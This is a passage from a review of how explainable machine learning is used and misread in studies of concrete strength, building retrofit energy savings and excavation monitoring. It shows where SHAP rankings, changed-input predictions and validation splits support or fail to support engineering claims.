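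Hossain's expanded dataset contains age, its logarithm and its square, and a decision tree can make the same split with any of the three. The model's choice among them is largely arbitrary, and so is the way SHAP divides the credit. The logarithm's high SHAP rank suggests that the model depends on age, but it is not evidence that strength grows logarithmically. Hossain also does not specify which of the ten models the SHAP plot describes.

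### Abrams' law and hydration

Two pieces of textbook knowledge serve as the usual check on these rankings. The engineer Duff Abrams found in the early twentieth century that concrete gets weaker as the water-cement ratio rises. In its usual form, Abrams' law is

$$S=\frac{A}{B^{\,w/c}}$$

where $S$ is the strength, $w/c$ is the water-cement ratio, and $A$ and $B$ are constants that depend on the materials, the age and the curing. With invented constants of $A=100$ MPa and $B=5$, a ratio of 0.4 gives 52.5 MPa and a ratio of 0.6 gives 38.1 MPa. The physical reason is that cement can bind only a limited amount of water, and the excess leaves pores.

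The other is hydration, the chemical reaction between cement and water. Its products gradually fill the space between the cement grains, so concrete gets stronger with age, quickly in the first weeks and more slowly afterwards. Slag and fly ash react later than cement. The models reproduce the general pattern. Hossain's partial dependence plot for age levels off after about 90 days, and the one by Nikoopayan Tak and colleagues rises steeply until about day 50.

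### What agreement with the textbook rules out

Ekanayake and colleagues write that their SHAP results match the usual behaviour of concrete, "thus validating the causality of ML predictions". Hossain concludes from a similar match that the models capture true physical mechanisms instead of relying solely on correlations.

Checking an explanation against engineering knowledge catches some mistakes. If someone had swapped the cement and water columns, or if the model depended mainly on the order of the rows, the explanation would probably look wrong to any engineer. A model trained on samples aged 1 to 365 days would also be suspect if it gave age no weight. The check takes a few minutes, and researchers should do it.

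Passing is far from proof of causality, however. In the public file, cement and age correlate positively with strength (0.49 and 0.34), and water correlates negatively (−0.27). A model that fits the file reasonably well will usually reproduce these directions, and so will its SHAP values. Ekanayake and colleagues treat the agreement between SHAP and the correlations as further validation, but both come from the same data. A correlation can mislead because of how the laboratories chose and tested their mixes, as in the invented case of fly-ash mixes crushed at 90 days. Estimating the causal effect of cement therefore requires an experiment or an explicit causal model.

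The rankings in the table also differ, yet researchers find them all consistent with textbook theory. They can all be consistent because neither Abrams' law nor hydration implies an order of importance. A ranking depends on how widely each input varies in the dataset as well as on how concrete behaves. Age ranks first or second in four of the studies, all of which use the public dataset, where ages run from one day to a year. Fu and colleagues crushed all their specimens at 28 days, so age cannot appear in their ranking, even though it affects the strength of their concrete too.

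In Hossain's study, the check is partly circular. The stated reason for adding the water-cement ratio was Abrams' law, and the logarithm of age was added because hydration is known to slow over time. When those inputs rank near the top, the ranking partly reflects the decision to add them.

Researchers can also overlook a mismatch between a model's explanation and known concrete behaviour. Nikoopayan Tak and colleagues describe a two-way partial dependence plot in which strength is highest at low water-cement ratios and ages under 20 days. This contradicts both their own plot for age alone and the fact that concrete gains strength as cement hydrates, yet they present it as evidence for the importance of sufficient curing time. The error may lie only in the description, but their check against known behaviour was not strict enough to catch it.

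The six studies compare only directions, rankings and the general shape of curves. A stricter check would compare how far the predicted strength falls between water-cement ratios of 0.4 and 0.6 with the fall measured in a separate set of experiments. An analyst could also test whether the model predicts similar strengths for two mixes with the same ratio but different amounts of cement and water, as Abrams' law implies.

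### The effects engineers know less about

Engineers already know from Abrams' law that extra water weakens concrete. A SHAP explanation would be more useful if it showed, for example, how much slag a mix can take at a given age, or whether superplasticizer affects strength other than by reducing the water needed. Published explanations conflict on these points, and their agreement with Abrams' law does not help to decide between them.

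The studies disagree most clearly about slag. Ekanayake and colleagues and Zhen and colleagues report that more slag raises the predicted strength. Nikoopayan Tak and colleagues, who used the same public file, write that more slag typically lowers it. But in their worked example, the absence of slag lowers the predicted strength by 3.85 MPa, and they write in their discussion that slag improves long-term strength. They may have misread a plot. Their model ranks the water-cement ratio and age highest, as expected, so it would pass the textbook check whichever statement about slag is right.

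Fu and colleagues have a similar problem with stone and sand. They conclude from one SHAP plot that both have a consistently positive relationship with strength, and from another that neither has a clear trend. They rank superplasticizer third in importance and explain that it improves strength by reducing the demand for water. But water is already a separate input in their model, so that effect should count toward water's importance. Superplasticizer's ranking might reflect a real additional effect, or it might be due to water or some other feature of the mixes that contain the additive.

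Small effects are hard for a model to learn, and errors in them are easy to miss. In the study by Ekanayake and colleagues, fly ash has an average absolute SHAP value of 0.58 MPa, compared with 7.66 for age and 6.28 for cement. The model's RMSE is about six times the fly ash value. A small effect can still be real, since random errors partly cancel over many samples, but accurate predictions are weak evidence for it. Work by Nikoopayan Tak and colleagues gives a measure of how weak this evidence is. They repeatedly removed the least important input and retrained the model until one input was left.

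| Inputs left in the model | R² |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.939 |
| Without fly ash | 0.937 |
| Water-cement ratio, age and slag | 0.903 |
| Water-cement ratio and age | 0.775 |
| Water-cement ratio only | 0.150 |

Leaving out fly ash lowered R² by less than 0.003. A model could therefore estimate the effect of fly ash quite wrongly and still have the lowest error of the models compared.

Researchers tend to supply a mechanism for an unfamiliar pattern after finding it. Zhen and colleagues found that slag had little effect on predictions at low doses and more at high doses, and attributed this to less heat during hydration and a finer pore structure. These are known effects of slag, but the data contain no measurements of heat or pores.

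Elhishi and colleagues go further and read the SHAP plot of a single mix as a list of recommended values for a strength of 40 psi (they evidently mean MPa), including 540 kg of cement, no slag and an age of 28 days. SHAP divides the prediction for a mix among the model's inputs and does not search for a better mix. The recommended amount of cement is the highest in the dataset, and the nearly identical mixes with these values reached 62 and 80 MPa. An engineer who followed the advice would pay for far more cement than a 40 MPa concrete needs.

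### Related mixes on both sides of the split

A laboratory usually casts several specimens from one recipe and crushes them at different ages, and each result becomes a separate row in the data. In the rows that Elhishi and colleagues print, one recipe with 332.5 kg of cement and 228 kg of water has a strength of 40.27 MPa at 270 days and 41.05 MPa at 365 days. If a random split puts the first row in the training data and the second in the test data, a model can match the recipe by its unusual quantities and predict the strength from the training row. The prediction will be off by less than 1 MPa even if the model has learned nothing general about concrete.

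Different recipes from one laboratory series can cause the same problem, because they share a cement, a quarry and a curing room. A tree ensemble may then use an exact amount of stone to identify the series. SHAP would correctly show that the model depends on the amount of stone, but an engineer might mistake this for an effect of stone on strength. The test score would not reveal this mistake, because the amount of stone also identifies the series in the test data.

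Removing duplicate rows does not stop related mixes from appearing in both the training and test data, because a recipe tested at two ages is not a duplicate. Zhen and colleagues and Nikoopayan Tak and colleagues each removed 25 identical rows, whereas Hossain reports finding only three. Nikoopayan Tak and colleagues also worked to give the training and test data similar distributions, and concluded that their error figures were reliable and unbiased. However, similar distributions do not rule out the problem, because related mixes in both sets would produce the same similarity.

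Peng and Zhu kept all ages of a recipe together when they split their 1,107 records. None of the five studies of the public file reports doing this, though it could be done by grouping rows with the same seven ingredient quantities. Splitting by laboratory is harder because the file does not identify the laboratories.

Hossain's results give some indication of how much the split matters. Besides the single random split, Hossain ran a ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other nine.

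| Model, with the added inputs | R², one random split | Mean R², ten-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.835 | 0.629 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.904 | 0.757 |
| Extra trees (a relative of the random forest) | 0.903 | 0.782 |

Cross-validation trained the models on 90% of the data instead of 80%, so the scores should have been slightly better, if anything. Hossain does not explain the drop. The ten parts may have been consecutive blocks of the file, which is the default in the software library that Hossain used. Neighbouring rows are often related mixes, so this would have kept many of them together and made the test harder. If so, the lower scores better indicate how the models would perform on an unfamiliar series of mixes. In cross-validation, the added inputs made no significant difference to gradient boosting (0.750 without them and 0.757 with them) but greatly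 improved linear regression (from 0.278 to 0.629).

### Tests on other concrete

Testing a model on concrete from another source is more informative than testing it on part of the original dataset. Zhen and colleagues applied their XGBoost model to 103 further samples, which they call "completely independent", and obtained an R² of 0.971 and an RMSE of 2.79 MPa. Models normally do worse on unfamiliar data, but this one did much better than on its own test set, where the RMSE was 4.82 MPa. The 103 samples also come from Yeh. The average absolute error was only 1.20 MPa, less than half the RMSE, so the model predicted most samples almost exactly and missed a few by a wide margin. This pattern would be expected if many of the samples were already in the training data, and Zhen and colleagues do not report checking for such overlap.

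Fu and colleagues made the opposite transfer, from their own mixes to the public file. Their model has no inputs for slag or age, so they tested it on the 175 public samples that had no slag and were 28 days old. The R² was 0.90 and the RMSE 3.58 MPa, compared with 0.94 and 2.71 MPa on their own 45 test mixes. When they added older samples, for a total of 311, the R² fell to 0.75. The first result is encouraging if the two datasets are separate, but they may not be, because the highest cement content and the lowest amounts of stone and sand in the Beijing data (540, 801 and 594 kg) are identical to those in the public file. This could be a coincidence, but Fu and colleagues do not comment on it.

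Fu and colleagues also tested the model on ten additional mixes, two of which are the same recipe. The average error was 2.9%, compared with 6.0% for the formula in the Chinese standard for mix design. The laboratory belonged to a construction project, but the training specimens cured at a steady 20 °C in at least 95% humidity, and Fu and colleagues accept that this limits the model's use on site. Ekanayake and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison of prediction methods for field-placed concrete but did not test their own model on such concrete.

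All of these tests evaluate predictions. A model can predict the strength of new mixes well even when its explanation attributes that strength to the wrong ingredient, especially if the ingredients vary together in the new mixes as they did in the training data.

### Casting new mixes to check an explanation

None of the six studies included new mixes cast to check what an explanation implied. The ten additional mixes by Fu and colleagues come closest, but any two different recipes among them differ in at least five of the six ingredients, so a difference in strength cannot be attributed to a particular ingredient.

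Their SHAP results do contain a claim that would be worth an experiment. According to Fu and colleagues, adding cement raises strength more when the mix contains a lot of water. Textbook knowledge does not settle whether this is true. The Chinese standard that they used for comparison gives the strength as

$$f=0.53\,f_{ce}\left(\frac{C+F}{W}-0.20\right)$$

where $f_{ce}$ is the strength of the cement itself, and $C$, $F$ and $W$ are the amounts of cement, mineral additions such as fly ash, and water. Suppose a laboratory increases the cement from 300 to 450 kg in a mix without fly ash, once with 150 kg of water and once with 220 kg. The table shows the gain in strength according to each formula, with the invented constants from above for Abrams' law and an invented cement strength of 45 MPa for the standard.

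| Water | Gain by Abrams' law | Gain by the Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kg | 13.8 MPa | 23.9 MPa |
| 220 kg | 14.8 MPa | 16.3 MPa |

With these constants, Abrams' law gives a slightly larger gain in the wetter mix, which agrees with the SHAP result. The formula in the standard instead gives a much larger gain in the drier mix. A researcher could therefore cite whichever formula matched the SHAP result.

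A first test would need only four recipes, combining two amounts of cement with two amounts of water, all within the range of the Beijing data. The laboratory would keep the superplasticizer and the ratio of stone to sand constant, cast several batches of each recipe, and crush them all at 28 days. The researchers should write down the strength gains that the explanation implies before they see the results. Fu and colleagues had already made more than 660 cubes for their training data, so a dozen more batches would have added little work.

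## Explanations drawn from building records and simulations for retrofit

A retrofit is an improvement to an existing building, such as wall insulation, new windows or a more efficient boiler. An owner choosing between retrofits wants to know how much energy each would save in that building. Engineers can estimate this with a site survey and a physics simulation, but a city or a large landlord may have thousands of buildings to assess. Researchers therefore train models to predict a building's energy use or rating from its fabric (the walls, roof, floor and windows), heating and cooling systems, size and climate.

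Retrofit studies then use the model in two ways. They change an input, such as wall insulation, and see how far the prediction falls, or they apply SHAP or a similar method to see which inputs push the prediction up. The two methods give different numbers, and some studies switch from one to the other without comment.

### Certificates, meters and simulated buildings

What an explanation describes depends on where the training data came from. Many studies use energy performance certificates (EPCs), for which an assessor records a building's features and a standard calculation turns them into a rating. British homes receive a score that places them in one of seven bands, from A (the most efficient) to G. The median score of certified homes in England was 66 (band D) in 2021, according to *Predicting the Energy Performance Certificates (EPC) of properties* by the ONS Data Science Campus.

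A model trained on energy performance certificates (EPCs) mostly learns the standard calculation, so a faithful explanation describes how that calculation treats each feature. The model also learns the assessors' mistakes. *A Comprehensive Approach for Automated Anomaly Detection and Enhancement of EPC Datasets* mentions frequent errors, including different assessments of the same property.

A building's energy rating can improve when the building itself has not. *EPC Mirage* (Melendez-Ramos and Vergara-Alert, 2026) examined 106,228 non-domestic premises in England and Wales that were assessed both before and after the rating calculation was revised in June 2022. The second rating was better for 80.5% of them, mostly premises that depend on electricity, but metered energy use showed no comparable change. The meter data were totals that could not be matched to individual premises, so they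 don't rule out real improvements in some of them. Still, a model trained on certificates from both periods could learn to associate electric heating with a good rating, and SHAP would accurately show that association even if the heaters used as much electricity as before.

Metered data record a building's actual energy use, which depends partly on its occupants. *EnergyStar++* (2019) applied SHAP to a model of commercial buildings in a US energy survey. The three strongest interactions paired floor area with the number of computers, the number of workers and the opening hours, which describe a building's use rather than its fabric. Similarly, a badly insulated house may have a low meter reading because its owners heat only one room, and a model could wrongly associate poor insulation with low energy use.

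The third source is simulation, in which a physics program calculates the energy use of invented but realistic buildings. Seraj, Abbaspour and Bahadori-Jahromi (2026), in *Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Energy Performance Assessment in Residential Buildings*, simulated more than 8,000 British homes and trained an XGBoost model on the results, with an R² above 0.98. An earlier model by the same group, trained on British certificates, reached about 0.82. They reasonably credit the greater consistency of the simulated data, but that data contains no faulty records or effects of unpredictable occupants. The higher score doesn't mean that the model would predict real homes better, and its explanations describe the simulator's equations and assumptions.

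### Why a SHAP share is not a saving

In a hypothetical example, a model predicts 180 kWh/m² a year for a home with insulated walls and 220 for one without. Half of all homes are uninsulated, so the average prediction is 200. For an uninsulated home, SHAP attributes the 20 kWh/m² above the average to the walls. But if an analyst changes the input to "insulated", the prediction falls by 40.

Both numbers are correct for this model. SHAP compares the home with the average home, which is already half insulated, while the retrofit number is the change in the model's prediction when the same home is retrofitted. The gap between them depends on how common the fault is.

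| Share of homes uninsulated | Average prediction | SHAP share for an uninsulated home | Average absolute SHAP value | Fall in prediction after insulating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 184 | +36 | 7.2 | 40 |
| 50% | 200 | +20 | 20 | 40 |
| 90% | 216 | +4 | 7.2 | 40 |

In the bottom row almost every home needs insulation, and the SHAP share is at its smallest.

Neither number is a measured saving. Insulated homes in the training data may also be newer and have better boilers, in which case some of the 40 is due to the boilers. Occupants may turn the heating up once the house retains heat better. After a real retrofit, the meter might show a fall of 25 or 50.

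### Housing units in Piedmont

In *An interpretable data analytics-based energy benchmarking process for supporting retrofit decisions*, Piscitelli, Razzano and colleagues (2025) at the Polytechnic of Turin used 48,917 energy certificates for single housing units, such as flats, in the Piedmont region to predict each unit's annual non-renewable energy need for heating and hot water per square metre. BART, a tree ensemble that also gives a range of uncertainty, performed best of the five models, with an R² of 0.81 and an RMSE of 44.5 kWh/m².

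Before explaining any predictions, Piscitelli and colleagues drew accumulated local effects (ALE) curves to look for places where the model contradicted physics. A unit with a higher ratio of exposed surface to volume loses more heat, so its predicted demand should be higher. But the curve for this ratio fluctuated, especially at high values, where there were few units. They removed the doubtful ranges of this input and two others, which excluded about 14% of the certificates, and retrained the model. The curve then rose as expected.

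The explanation was useful because it showed where the model should not be trusted. However, the researchers removed data because the old curve disagreed with physics, so the new curve is weaker evidence of physical correctness than it looks. The RMSE fell to 39.9 kWh/m² but R² stayed at 0.8, which suggests that the remaining units were more alike and therefore easier to predict.

Piscitelli and colleagues explained single predictions with breakdown plots instead of SHAP. A breakdown plot starts from the average prediction, sets the inputs to the building's own values one at a time, and shows how much the prediction changes at each step. Unlike SHAP, it uses only one order of the inputs, so the order affects the result. The team put the inputs that a retrofit doesn't change first and those it changes last, so the plots from before and after the retrofit can differ only in the last few steps.

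The test case was a 36 m² unit built in 1960. Its walls had a U-value of 1.53, meaning that 1.53 watts pass through each square metre for every degree of temperature difference between inside and outside. The simulated retrofit lowered the walls' U-value to 0.23 and the windows' from 3.27 to 1.30.

| kWh/m² a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 184.5 | 184.5 |
| Contribution of the walls | +75.1 | about −137 |
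| Prediction for this unit | 311.4 | 74.5 |

The walls contribute 75 to the prediction before the retrofit, but improving them lowers it by about 212, nearly three times as much. The ratio is larger than in the invented example because the new walls are far better than the dataset's average wall, which has a U-value of 1.10. An owner who took the possible saving from the first plot would greatly underestimate the saving the model predicts.

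The total fall is 76% by these figures (Piscitelli and colleagues give 77.4%). A new boiler alone would reduce the prediction to 255 kWh/m², and both measures together would reduce it to 51.4. The separate savings add to 293 kWh/m², but the combined saving is 260. This makes physical sense because a well-insulated flat needs less heat, so an efficient boiler saves less. Piscitelli and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the order of inputs in their plots, but the order can't change the prediction, only how it is divided among the inputs.

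Finally, they compared the unit with others of similar size, shape and climate. Its predicted energy demand fell from the 89th percentile to the 3rd after the wall and window retrofit. The prediction for the unit's original state was close to the 303.4 kWh/m² on its certificate, but the retrofit was only simulated.

### Simulated shops, offices and hotels

Researchers who use simulated data can at least check the predicted saving against the simulator. Jain, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data-Driven Decision Support for Building Retrofit Planning*, using ComStock, the US Department of Energy's simulated stock of commercial buildings. They trained tree ensembles on 80% of its 149,272 buildings to predict yearly energy use per square foot, and the best, CatBoost, had a test R² of 0.93. They aimed to screen for buildings and measures that deserve a detailed engineering study.

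The SHAP results pointed mainly to the area of the outer walls and roof and to the cooling system. Retrofits don't aim to reduce wall area, so that result gives owners little guidance. The cooling result could mislead them, because in most building types more efficient cooling equipment was associated with higher predicted energy use. An owner who tried to reverse every input with a positive SHAP value would therefore buy a less efficient chiller. Jain and colleagues suggest that efficient equipment tends to be installed in buildings that need a lot of cooling, and they state that SHAP describes the model, not physical causes.

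To estimate savings, Jain and colleagues changed the model's inputs. Replacing old incandescent lighting with LEDs lowered predicted energy use by 4% in grocery stores and 18% in small hotels. Where the building already had compact fluorescent lamps or similar, the reduction was usually between 0.8% and 3.5%. Owners need to know this difference, but a single importance score for lighting would hide it.

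They then compared the average savings with ComStock's own upgrade simulations, in which the physics program recalculates each building with the new component.

| Upgrade and building type | Trained model | Physics simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LED lighting, small hotels | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| LED lighting, stand-alone shops | about 4.6% | about 4.7% |
| New windows, stand-alone shops | about 3.6% | about 3.6% |
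| New windows, small offices | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| New windows, small hotels | 5.2% | 2.6% |

The lighting figures agree fairly well, but for windows the model predicted twice the simulated saving in small hotels and two to three times as much in grocery stores and hospitals. Jain and colleagues explain that windows affect heating and cooling in complicated ways that the trained model captures only indirectly. Their paper also gives two sets of window savings without reconciling them. An earlier chart shows 3.59% for small hotels and 2% for stand-alone shops, while the comparison shows 5.2% and 3.6%. Perhaps the averages cover different groups of buildings.

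They conclude that the estimates are "directionally reliable". LED lamps and better windows nearly always save some energy, so the direction of their effect is easy to predict. When most savings are only a few percent, an error of a factor of two can easily rank the wrong measure first. The comparison is still the best check in this group of studies, although it tests the changed-input predictions, not the SHAP values. It also uses the simulator that produced the training data, so even perfect agreement would not show whether the predictions hold for real buildings.

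A model can also predict the saving directly. *Explainable AI and Multi Objective Optimization for Energy Retrofits in Residential Neighborhoods* (2024) simulated residential neighbourhoods before and after a retrofit, trained XGBoost to predict the energy saved and applied SHAP to that model. SHAP shows why the model predicts a larger saving for one neighbourhood than the average, which is much closer to what a planner wants to know, although the savings are still simulated.

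### A classifier trained on past retrofits

In 2025, researchers on an EU-funded project built a classifier that recommends retrofit measures without first predicting energy use. They trained it on 198 Latvian residential buildings whose owners had already retrofitted them. The inputs are mostly facts a homeowner would know, such as the year of construction, the number of floors, and the current and desired energy classes. A neural network uses them to estimate a probability for each of four measures: work on the outer structure, new engineering systems such as ventilation, a new water-heating system, and heating from renewable sources.

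In the first SHAP plots, the most influential inputs for all four measures were the building's town, county and region. The data include 198 buildings in 122 towns, so the network could practically memorise what each town's buildings had received. The SHAP plots exposed this problem, which the accuracy figure did not show. When the researchers removed the location inputs, accuracy barely changed (0.828 before and 0.834 after).

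After that, the current energy class ranked first for structural work and for renewable heating. The researchers also added an input for the size of the planned improvement, calculated as the difference between the upper limits of the two energy classes. For a building larger than 250 m², going from class D (up to 100 kWh/m²) to class B (up to 60 kWh/m²) gives a value of 40 kWh/m².

Two of the measures applied to only 5% and 6% of the buildings, so the researchers balanced the data by generating about 1,000 synthetic buildings with a generative adversarial network. In such a network, one neural network produces artificial rows and another tries to tell them from real ones, until the two kinds are hard to distinguish. Similarity to the real data was 78% for single columns but only 66% for the relationships between pairs of columns. The second figure matters more because a classifier learns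 these relationships and SHAP displays them.

Interpreting the results requires three metrics besides accuracy. Precision is the share of recommended retrofit measures that the owners had installed, recall is the share of installed measures that the network recommended, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The researchers averaged each metric over the four retrofit measures. The last row of the table adds a comparison they did not make, with a simple rule that recommends the two common measures for every building and never the two rare ones. Its scores are calculated from how often each measure occurs in the whole dataset.

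| Tested on real buildings | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on real data | 0.842 | 0.384 | 0.415 | 0.401 |
| Network trained on real and synthetic data | 0.654 | 0.408 | 0.639 | 0.446 |
| Same two measures for every building | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The network trained on real data does about as well as a rule that recommends the same retrofits for every building. The published SHAP plots apparently come from networks trained before the synthetic data was added, so they are detailed explanations of recommendations that were hardly better than a fixed list.

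The synthetic data improved recall. The researchers' headline improvement of up to 53% is about the relative rise in recall from their first network to their last. Precision barely changed, though they consider it the key metric because a wrong recommendation costs the owner money. It reached 0.63 only when the test data also included synthetic buildings. The real test set had about 50 buildings, of which perhaps three had received each rare measure, so correctly identifying one more of those would raise average recall by about 0.08. The researchers also seem to have trained the generator on all 198 buildings, including those in the test set, which may have inflated the result.

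A new network trained with the same procedure on records from England and Wales reached an accuracy of 0.78 and an F1 of 0.80. This supports the researchers' view that the small Latvian dataset caused most of the trouble, but the SHAP findings they discuss all come from the Latvian data.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would only reproduce owners' choices, and they may have chosen structural work because of a subsidy or because a local contractor offered it. If SHAP shows that a poor energy class raises the probability of structural work, it describes past decisions, not the energy they saved. The Latvian file lists each building's energy consumption before the retrofit and its energy class afterwards. The researchers could have used these to begin checking savings, but they used both as inputs.

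### Grouping homes by their explanations

Researchers have also used SHAP to group homes for policy. *An explainable AI framework for prioritising EPC D-G retrofits* (2026) used 9.7 million energy performance certificates for homes in England and Wales rated D to G, the bands below the government's target of C by 2035. An XGBoost model predicted each home's carbon emissions with an R² of 0.82. The researchers then clustered the homes using their SHAP values.

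Homes are easier to compare by their SHAP values than by their raw features. Floor area is in square metres and wall type is a category, so it is hard to measure the distance between two homes using the features themselves. SHAP values are all in the unit of the prediction, so two homes with high predicted emissions for the same reasons end up close together even if their recorded features differ.

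Clustering grouped the homes into four types, two of them urgent. The urgent types are large, exposed, uninsulated homes that need extensive work on the building fabric, and partly insulated homes with gas boilers that are suitable for a change of heating system. A second clustering sorted local authorities into five groups by heat demand, tenure and the scale of the work.

Homes within the SHAP-based groups resembled each other more than homes within groups from existing certificate-based methods. This makes the groups convenient for planning, but it doesn't show that homes in a group would save similar amounts from the same measure. The invented example gives a reason to doubt that they would, since an uninsulated home's SHAP share ranges from +4 to +36 depending on the rest of the stock, while the effect of insulating it stays at 40. The recommendation to insulate uninsulated homes is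 still sensible, but it follows from building physics and doesn't depend on the clusters.

### From an important input to a recommended measure

Some inputs that are important to a model don't help an owner choose a retrofit. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), whether the building is residential had the highest average absolute SHAP value, 2.40, compared with 0.51 for total floor area and 0.14 for building age. This ranking may be faithful to the model, but an owner can't change any of these three inputs by insulating a wall.

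In the homes that Seraj and colleagues simulated, the most influential inputs were air leakage, the thermostat setting and the type of heating, with effects of more than 50 kWh/m² in some cases. The U-values of walls, roof, floor and windows usually had effects of 10 to 20 kWh/m². They point out that more than half of the measures installed under a large British retrofit programme were insulation. Based on their ranking, they suggest that sealing air leaks may often save as much energy as insulation, or more, at lower cost.

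They may be right, but the SHAP values are weak evidence for their claim. The fabric is split into four inputs, while air leakage is a single input. A contractor who insulates the walls, roof and floor changes three of the fabric inputs together, and three effects of 10 to 20 add up to an effect comparable to that of leakage. The size of each effect also depends on the range of values in the simulations, which the researchers chose to cover the possibilities evenly rather than to reflect how leaky British homes are. With the simulator already set up, they could have tested the claim more directly by running the same homes once with fewer leaks and once with more insulation. Seraj and colleagues do caution that large programmes need much more consideration, and that future work should use measured energy data.

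*Enhancing retrofitting measure assessment in residential buildings* (2026) calculates weights for its retrofit assessment criteria from a matrix of SHAP interaction values, which separates each input's own effect from its joint effects with other inputs. A scoring rule called ERUNS then puts the criteria on a common scale and produces one score per retrofit measure. An advantage of this method is that the weights come from data and anyone can trace them, whereas weights from an expert panel may depend largely on who was on the panel.

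But a weight in a decision should express how much a criterion matters to the person deciding, whereas a SHAP value expresses how much an input moves a model's predictions across a particular set of buildings. Suppose that in the invented example only 10% of homes are uninsulated, half have an old boiler, and an old boiler adds 30 kWh/m². Even without interactions, the average absolute SHAP value is 7.2 for insulation and 15 for the boiler. Weights in proportion to these values would give the boiler about two thirds of the total. Yet for a home with both faults, insulation lowers the prediction by 40 and a new boiler by only 30. If the costs are equal, the weights favour the wrong measure because most other homes already have insulation.

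The method ranks retrofit measures for a set of real residential buildings, but checking whether the ranking is good would require comparing it with the savings those measures achieve. For a single home, it seems simpler to change the inputs one at a time, compare the predicted savings with the costs, and let the owner decide how much comfort or disruption matters.

### Energy use before and after real retrofits

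None of these studies compared its explanations with energy use before and after real retrofits, and a brief search found no others that had. Researchers have asked people, including 137 participants in one survey, how useful they find retrofit explanations, but this doesn't test whether the explanations are right about buildings.

The effect of a retrofit can be measured. Skipton, a British building society, published measurements of a single house before and after improvements to its fabric. The house originally lost 322 ± 15 watts for every degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, and the work reduced this by 175 watts, or about 54%. The U-value of the walls fell by 67% and air leakage by about 47%. No machine learning was involved, but a model's predictions would have to match measurements like these.

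One such house would not be enough to test an explanation. The owners improved the floor, ceiling, walls, windows and doors, so researchers cannot tell how much of the total reduction was due to the walls. They would need homes that received one measure at a time, or enough homes with different combinations to separate the effects. They would also need similar homes without a retrofit, to account for mild winters and changes in energy prices, and would have to record the model's predicted saving for each measure before the work began. Landlords who renovate in stages could supply much of this data from ordinary meter readings.

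## Explanations drawn from site monitoring of excavations and tunnels

Digging in a city moves the surrounding ground, so contractors install instruments to detect dangerous movement early. Researchers can therefore train models on measurements taken during excavation and tunnelling, whereas many retrofit studies depend on certificates or simulations.

In a deep excavation, a retaining wall holds back the soil while the crew digs. The wall bends towards the pit as it loses support on that side, and the ground behind it sinks, along with any pipes and buildings. Researchers predict how far the wall will bend, how much the ground will settle, or how likely a neighbouring building is to move too far. The inputs include the depth of the pit, the groundwater level, the soil's properties and readings from other instruments.

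A tunnel boring machine (TBM) supplies far more data. In soft ground, contractors often use an earth pressure balance shield, which holds the excavated soil under pressure in a chamber so that the tunnel face doesn't collapse. Hydraulic cylinders move the machine forward by pushing against the finished lining, which the crew extends one ring at a time. Sensors record the thrust of the cylinders, the torque on the cutting wheel, the chamber pressure and many other quantities. Researchers use these readings and the geology to predict surface settlement, movement of the tunnel roof (crown convergence), the machine's speed, or its distance from the planned route.

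### A building beside a metro station pit

Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards trustworthy excavation-induced risk warning for adjacent building*, studied a pit for Jing'an Temple station in Shanghai. The pit was 112.5 m long, 23.8 m deep and less than 10 m from an electrical substation. The data cover 122 days and 46 monitoring points, which the researchers grouped into nine inputs. Three describe settlement of the ground around the pit, two the sideways deflection of the wall, one the wall's vertical movement, and three the settlement of buried pipes. The output is ground settlement at the neighbouring building.

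Each input came from only three to ten points, so Pan and colleagues simulated more data. For each input on each day, they fitted one of three standard types of probability curve to the readings and drew 6,000 random values from it. They used 80% of the simulated values to train a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes a series in order and carries information forward from earlier steps, and tested it on the rest.

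For each day, the method gives a distribution of possible settlements, $g_t(y)$, and updates it as new readings arrive. The probability of a risk level is the part of the distribution between that level's limits. Medium risk means a settlement of 1.6 to 1.7 mm, so its probability on day $t$ is

$$P_t(\text{medium})=\int_{1.6}^{1.7} g_t(y)\,dy$$

The other bands are also 0.1 mm wide, up to the extreme level, which starts at 1.8 mm and at which excavation should stop. Pan and colleagues describe these limits as illustrative. The mean absolute error on the test data was 0.131, presumably in millimetres, so a typical error is enough to put the building in the wrong band. The probability of passing 1.8 mm for the first time peaked at 2.32% on day 36. When the researchers added random noise to the data, the peak stayed between days 33 and 38, which suggests the method is stable.

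However, the simulated values make the inputs look more certain than they are. On the first day, one ground settlement input had a mean of 3.81 mm and a standard deviation of 0.61 mm. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval for the mean of 3.79 to 3.82 mm, based on the 6,000 simulated values. The input came from four monitoring points, and with one reading from each, the interval would be about 2.8 to 4.8 mm. The test values also come from the same fitted curves as the training values, so they are not independent measurements.

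Pan and colleagues explained the model with a sensitivity index instead of SHAP:

$$S_i=\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_i}\cdot\frac{E(X_i)}{E(Y)}$$

Here $Y$ is the predicted settlement, $X_i$ is an input and $E$ is an average. An index of 0.35 means that raising the input by 1% of its average raises the prediction by about 0.35% of its average. The three inputs for ground settlement around the pit had the highest indices, at 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, while those for wall deflection had only 0.08 and 0.06.

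This ranking is a sensible guide to monitoring, and Pan and colleagues recommend more frequent readings at the top-ranked points. Wall deflection could still matter despite its low rank, because the ground behind a wall sinks when the wall bends, and the model already has that settlement among its inputs. The index also depends on where an input's zero point is set. Readings for the rainwater pipe ranged from −9.6 to 9.2 mm, with an average of 2.2 mm. If they had averaged zero, the index would have been zero no matter how strongly the model relied on them.

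The researchers then ran the model in reverse to find which pit readings accompany each risk level. The top-ranked input exceeded 10 mm with a probability of 11.4% at low risk, rising to 36.6% at the highest level they examined, and they propose a warning once it passes 10 mm. But an engineer who sees such a reading needs the opposite probability, that of high risk given the reading. Suppose the building is at the highest level on 5% of days, and the reading exceeds 10 mm on 36.6% of those days and on 15% of all others. The probability that a warning is right is then

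$$\frac{0.05\times0.366}{0.05\times0.366+0.95\times0.15}\approx 0.11$$

Roughly eight warnings in nine would be false alarms. That may be acceptable for a cheap extra inspection, but not for stopping the dig.

### Two displacements that predict each other

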